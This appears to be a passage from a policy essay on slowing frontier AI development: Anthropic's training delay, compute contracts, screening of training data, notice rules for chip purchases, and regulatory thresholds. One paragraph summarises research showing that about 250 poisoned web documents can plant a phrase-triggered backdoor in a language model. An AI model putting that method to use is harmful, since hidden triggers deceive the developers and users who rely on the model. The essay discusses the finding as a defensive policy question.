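| 14-day wait at Anthropic, kept up as progress speeds up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
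| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that a rule covering every small improvement to a model will be in force by January 2027. Still, the comparison suggests that limiting how developers use a new model matters more than when they start training one.

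Outsiders can't verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new one. But Anthropic's October filing listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, and a false statement there would carry legal penalties, which is some evidence that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining and would spend the time on later training stages anyway. The published information cannot rule that out.

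### Do take-or-pay contracts make a pause costlier?

At Anthropic's recent rates of spending, the capacity it uses for six weeks of training, research and internal work costs about $3 billion. It would owe most of that even if the machines sat idle, whereas a developer that rented chips by the hour could stop paying when it stopped training.

During a short delay to training, Anthropic could still use the capacity to serve customers, who want more compute than it has. Its revenue was $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter, so the delay may cost little or even bring in money. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

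A long pause would be riskier for Anthropic, because its customers can leave sooner than it can get out of its commitments to suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use. In June its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, about 4 cents for every dollar Anthropic had committed to its suppliers. If a competitor released a better model during a year-long pause, Anthropic could lose much of its revenue and still owe the minimum payments. To meet these commitments, Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

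Anthropic's shareholders could not easily stop a pause. The founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, and the directors must weigh the company's public mission against profit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But Anthropic would still be bound by its contracts with suppliers and lenders. A long pause would be much easier to reconcile with the SpaceXAI rental, which Anthropic will be able to cancel on 90 days' notice, than with its minimum commitments to Amazon or Google. Outsiders can't tell whether any supplier has agreed to suspend payments if a government orders a halt, because much of the contract text is blacked out.

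Competition also makes it harder for a developer to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry takes part. The six-week delay is a modest counterexample. If every developer paused, none would have to fear losing customers to a better model, but they would still have to pay their bills, and slower progress might still bring in less revenue than they counted on when they signed their contracts.

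### Screening what developers collect

Developers screen data for content they don't want a model to learn, such as detailed instructions for weapons. They usually run a filter that takes little compute over all the data, then run a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, on whatever the filter flags.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of small models. This did not reduce the models' general ability, and they still lacked the knowledge after the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information when someone put it in a prompt. Developers have to screen data this way between acquiring it and training on it, because they can't reliably remove knowledge from a finished model.

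Missed content can be illegal to possess as well as dangerous. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that LAION's image dataset, which had been public for over a year, linked to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024.

Poisoned data is harder to find because attackers try to make it look ordinary. An attacker publishes documents that teach a model to behave differently in response to a particular phrase, and waits for crawlers to collect them. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a harmless test behavior, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Larger models were no better protected, even though they trained on far more clean text. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's cleaned web pages,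 250 documents would make up one in every 39 million.

Cost is a weak reason not to screen pretraining data, since even a model with 30 billion parameters could read 39 billion web pages for about $3.7 million. But a classifier catches only what its designers thought to look for, and nobody has shown that the finding about 250 documents holds for the largest models or for more harmful behavior. Mathur reports that Anthropic is working on its pretraining data to improve alignment. No American frontier AI law requires such screening, and the EU asks developers to describe how they removed illegal content, usually after the model is on the market.

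### Earlier notice

Governments could learn about large compute purchases when a developer signs the contract. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100s for a year. A reporting rule for contracts above $1 billion would therefore cover anyone renting enough for a very large training run and exempt nearly every ordinary cloud customer.

The rule would have to cover chip purchases too, or Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would be exempt. It would produce some false alarms, since developers announce more than they build and contracts rarely specify what the chips are for. The main objection is that a leak would show competitors a developer's plans. An agency could keep the reports confidential, and the companies already show such contracts to their banks.

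Notice before training would tell officials more about the model, but it would come later. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three days, so a notice sent two weeks after crossing it could arrive after the run had ended. The EU's notification duty gives useful warning only because it also applies once a developer learns that it will cross the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Mathur explains that companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and that regulators could block the training.

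The weak point is who judges the assessment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the idea but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Lifland would rather cap the compute that developers spend on AI research than rely on blocking models that reach certain capabilities. A cap requires less judgment about any single model, but it requires a reliable way to separate research compute from compute used to serve customers when the same chips do both. Notice of contracts would give officials only the total.

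For data, the equivalent is a record of the source, date and terms that the developer makes when it acquires a dataset. Sher Tremonte expects the question for developers to become whether their data can survive an audit of its origins. Storage is no obstacle, since a 200-byte entry for each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would fill about two terabytes. A rule requiring this record would have forced Anthropic to either record the source of the pirated books downloaded in 2021 or falsify a legally required record, though it would not have stopped anyone there from downloading them. Auditors would need access without waiting for a lawsuit, because a record that only the developer reads would have changed nothing during those 38 months.

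Courts are another route, and in November California nonprofits asked one to bar five groups of developers from building more capable systems, according to EconoTimes. A final ruling could take as long as it did in ROSS, though a judge can act on a request for a temporary order within weeks, as the Oslo order shows.

### The risk of fixing the wrong target

The usual argument against moving early is that nobody yet knows what to regulate. Amodei now wants legislation but partly accepts this. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that law moves far more slowly than AI, but that early uncertainty made the right policies hard to design. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' statement, warned in a comment on it that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

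In several cases, the rules have fallen behind acquisition or changed before they applied. Nvidia designed the H800 around BIS's 2022 export controls within months, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, and New York rewrote its act before it took effect.

Choosing the wrong target does the most damage in rules that limit what companies may buy or build, because companies design around them and lose sales or time. A reporting rule that asks for the wrong figure does less harm, since developers waste some effort on paperwork and their reports may show officials what to ask for instead. That is a good reason to begin with notice and record-keeping rules, even if one doubts that anyone can yet write sound limits.

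Later laws can copy a bad threshold from a reporting rule that has ended. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a reporting duty that lasted 15 months. California and New York have since put the same figure into law, and the main federal bill uses it too, although the largest training runs had exceeded it before any of those laws existed. If each threshold had an expiry date, legislators would have to justify the number again before renewing it.
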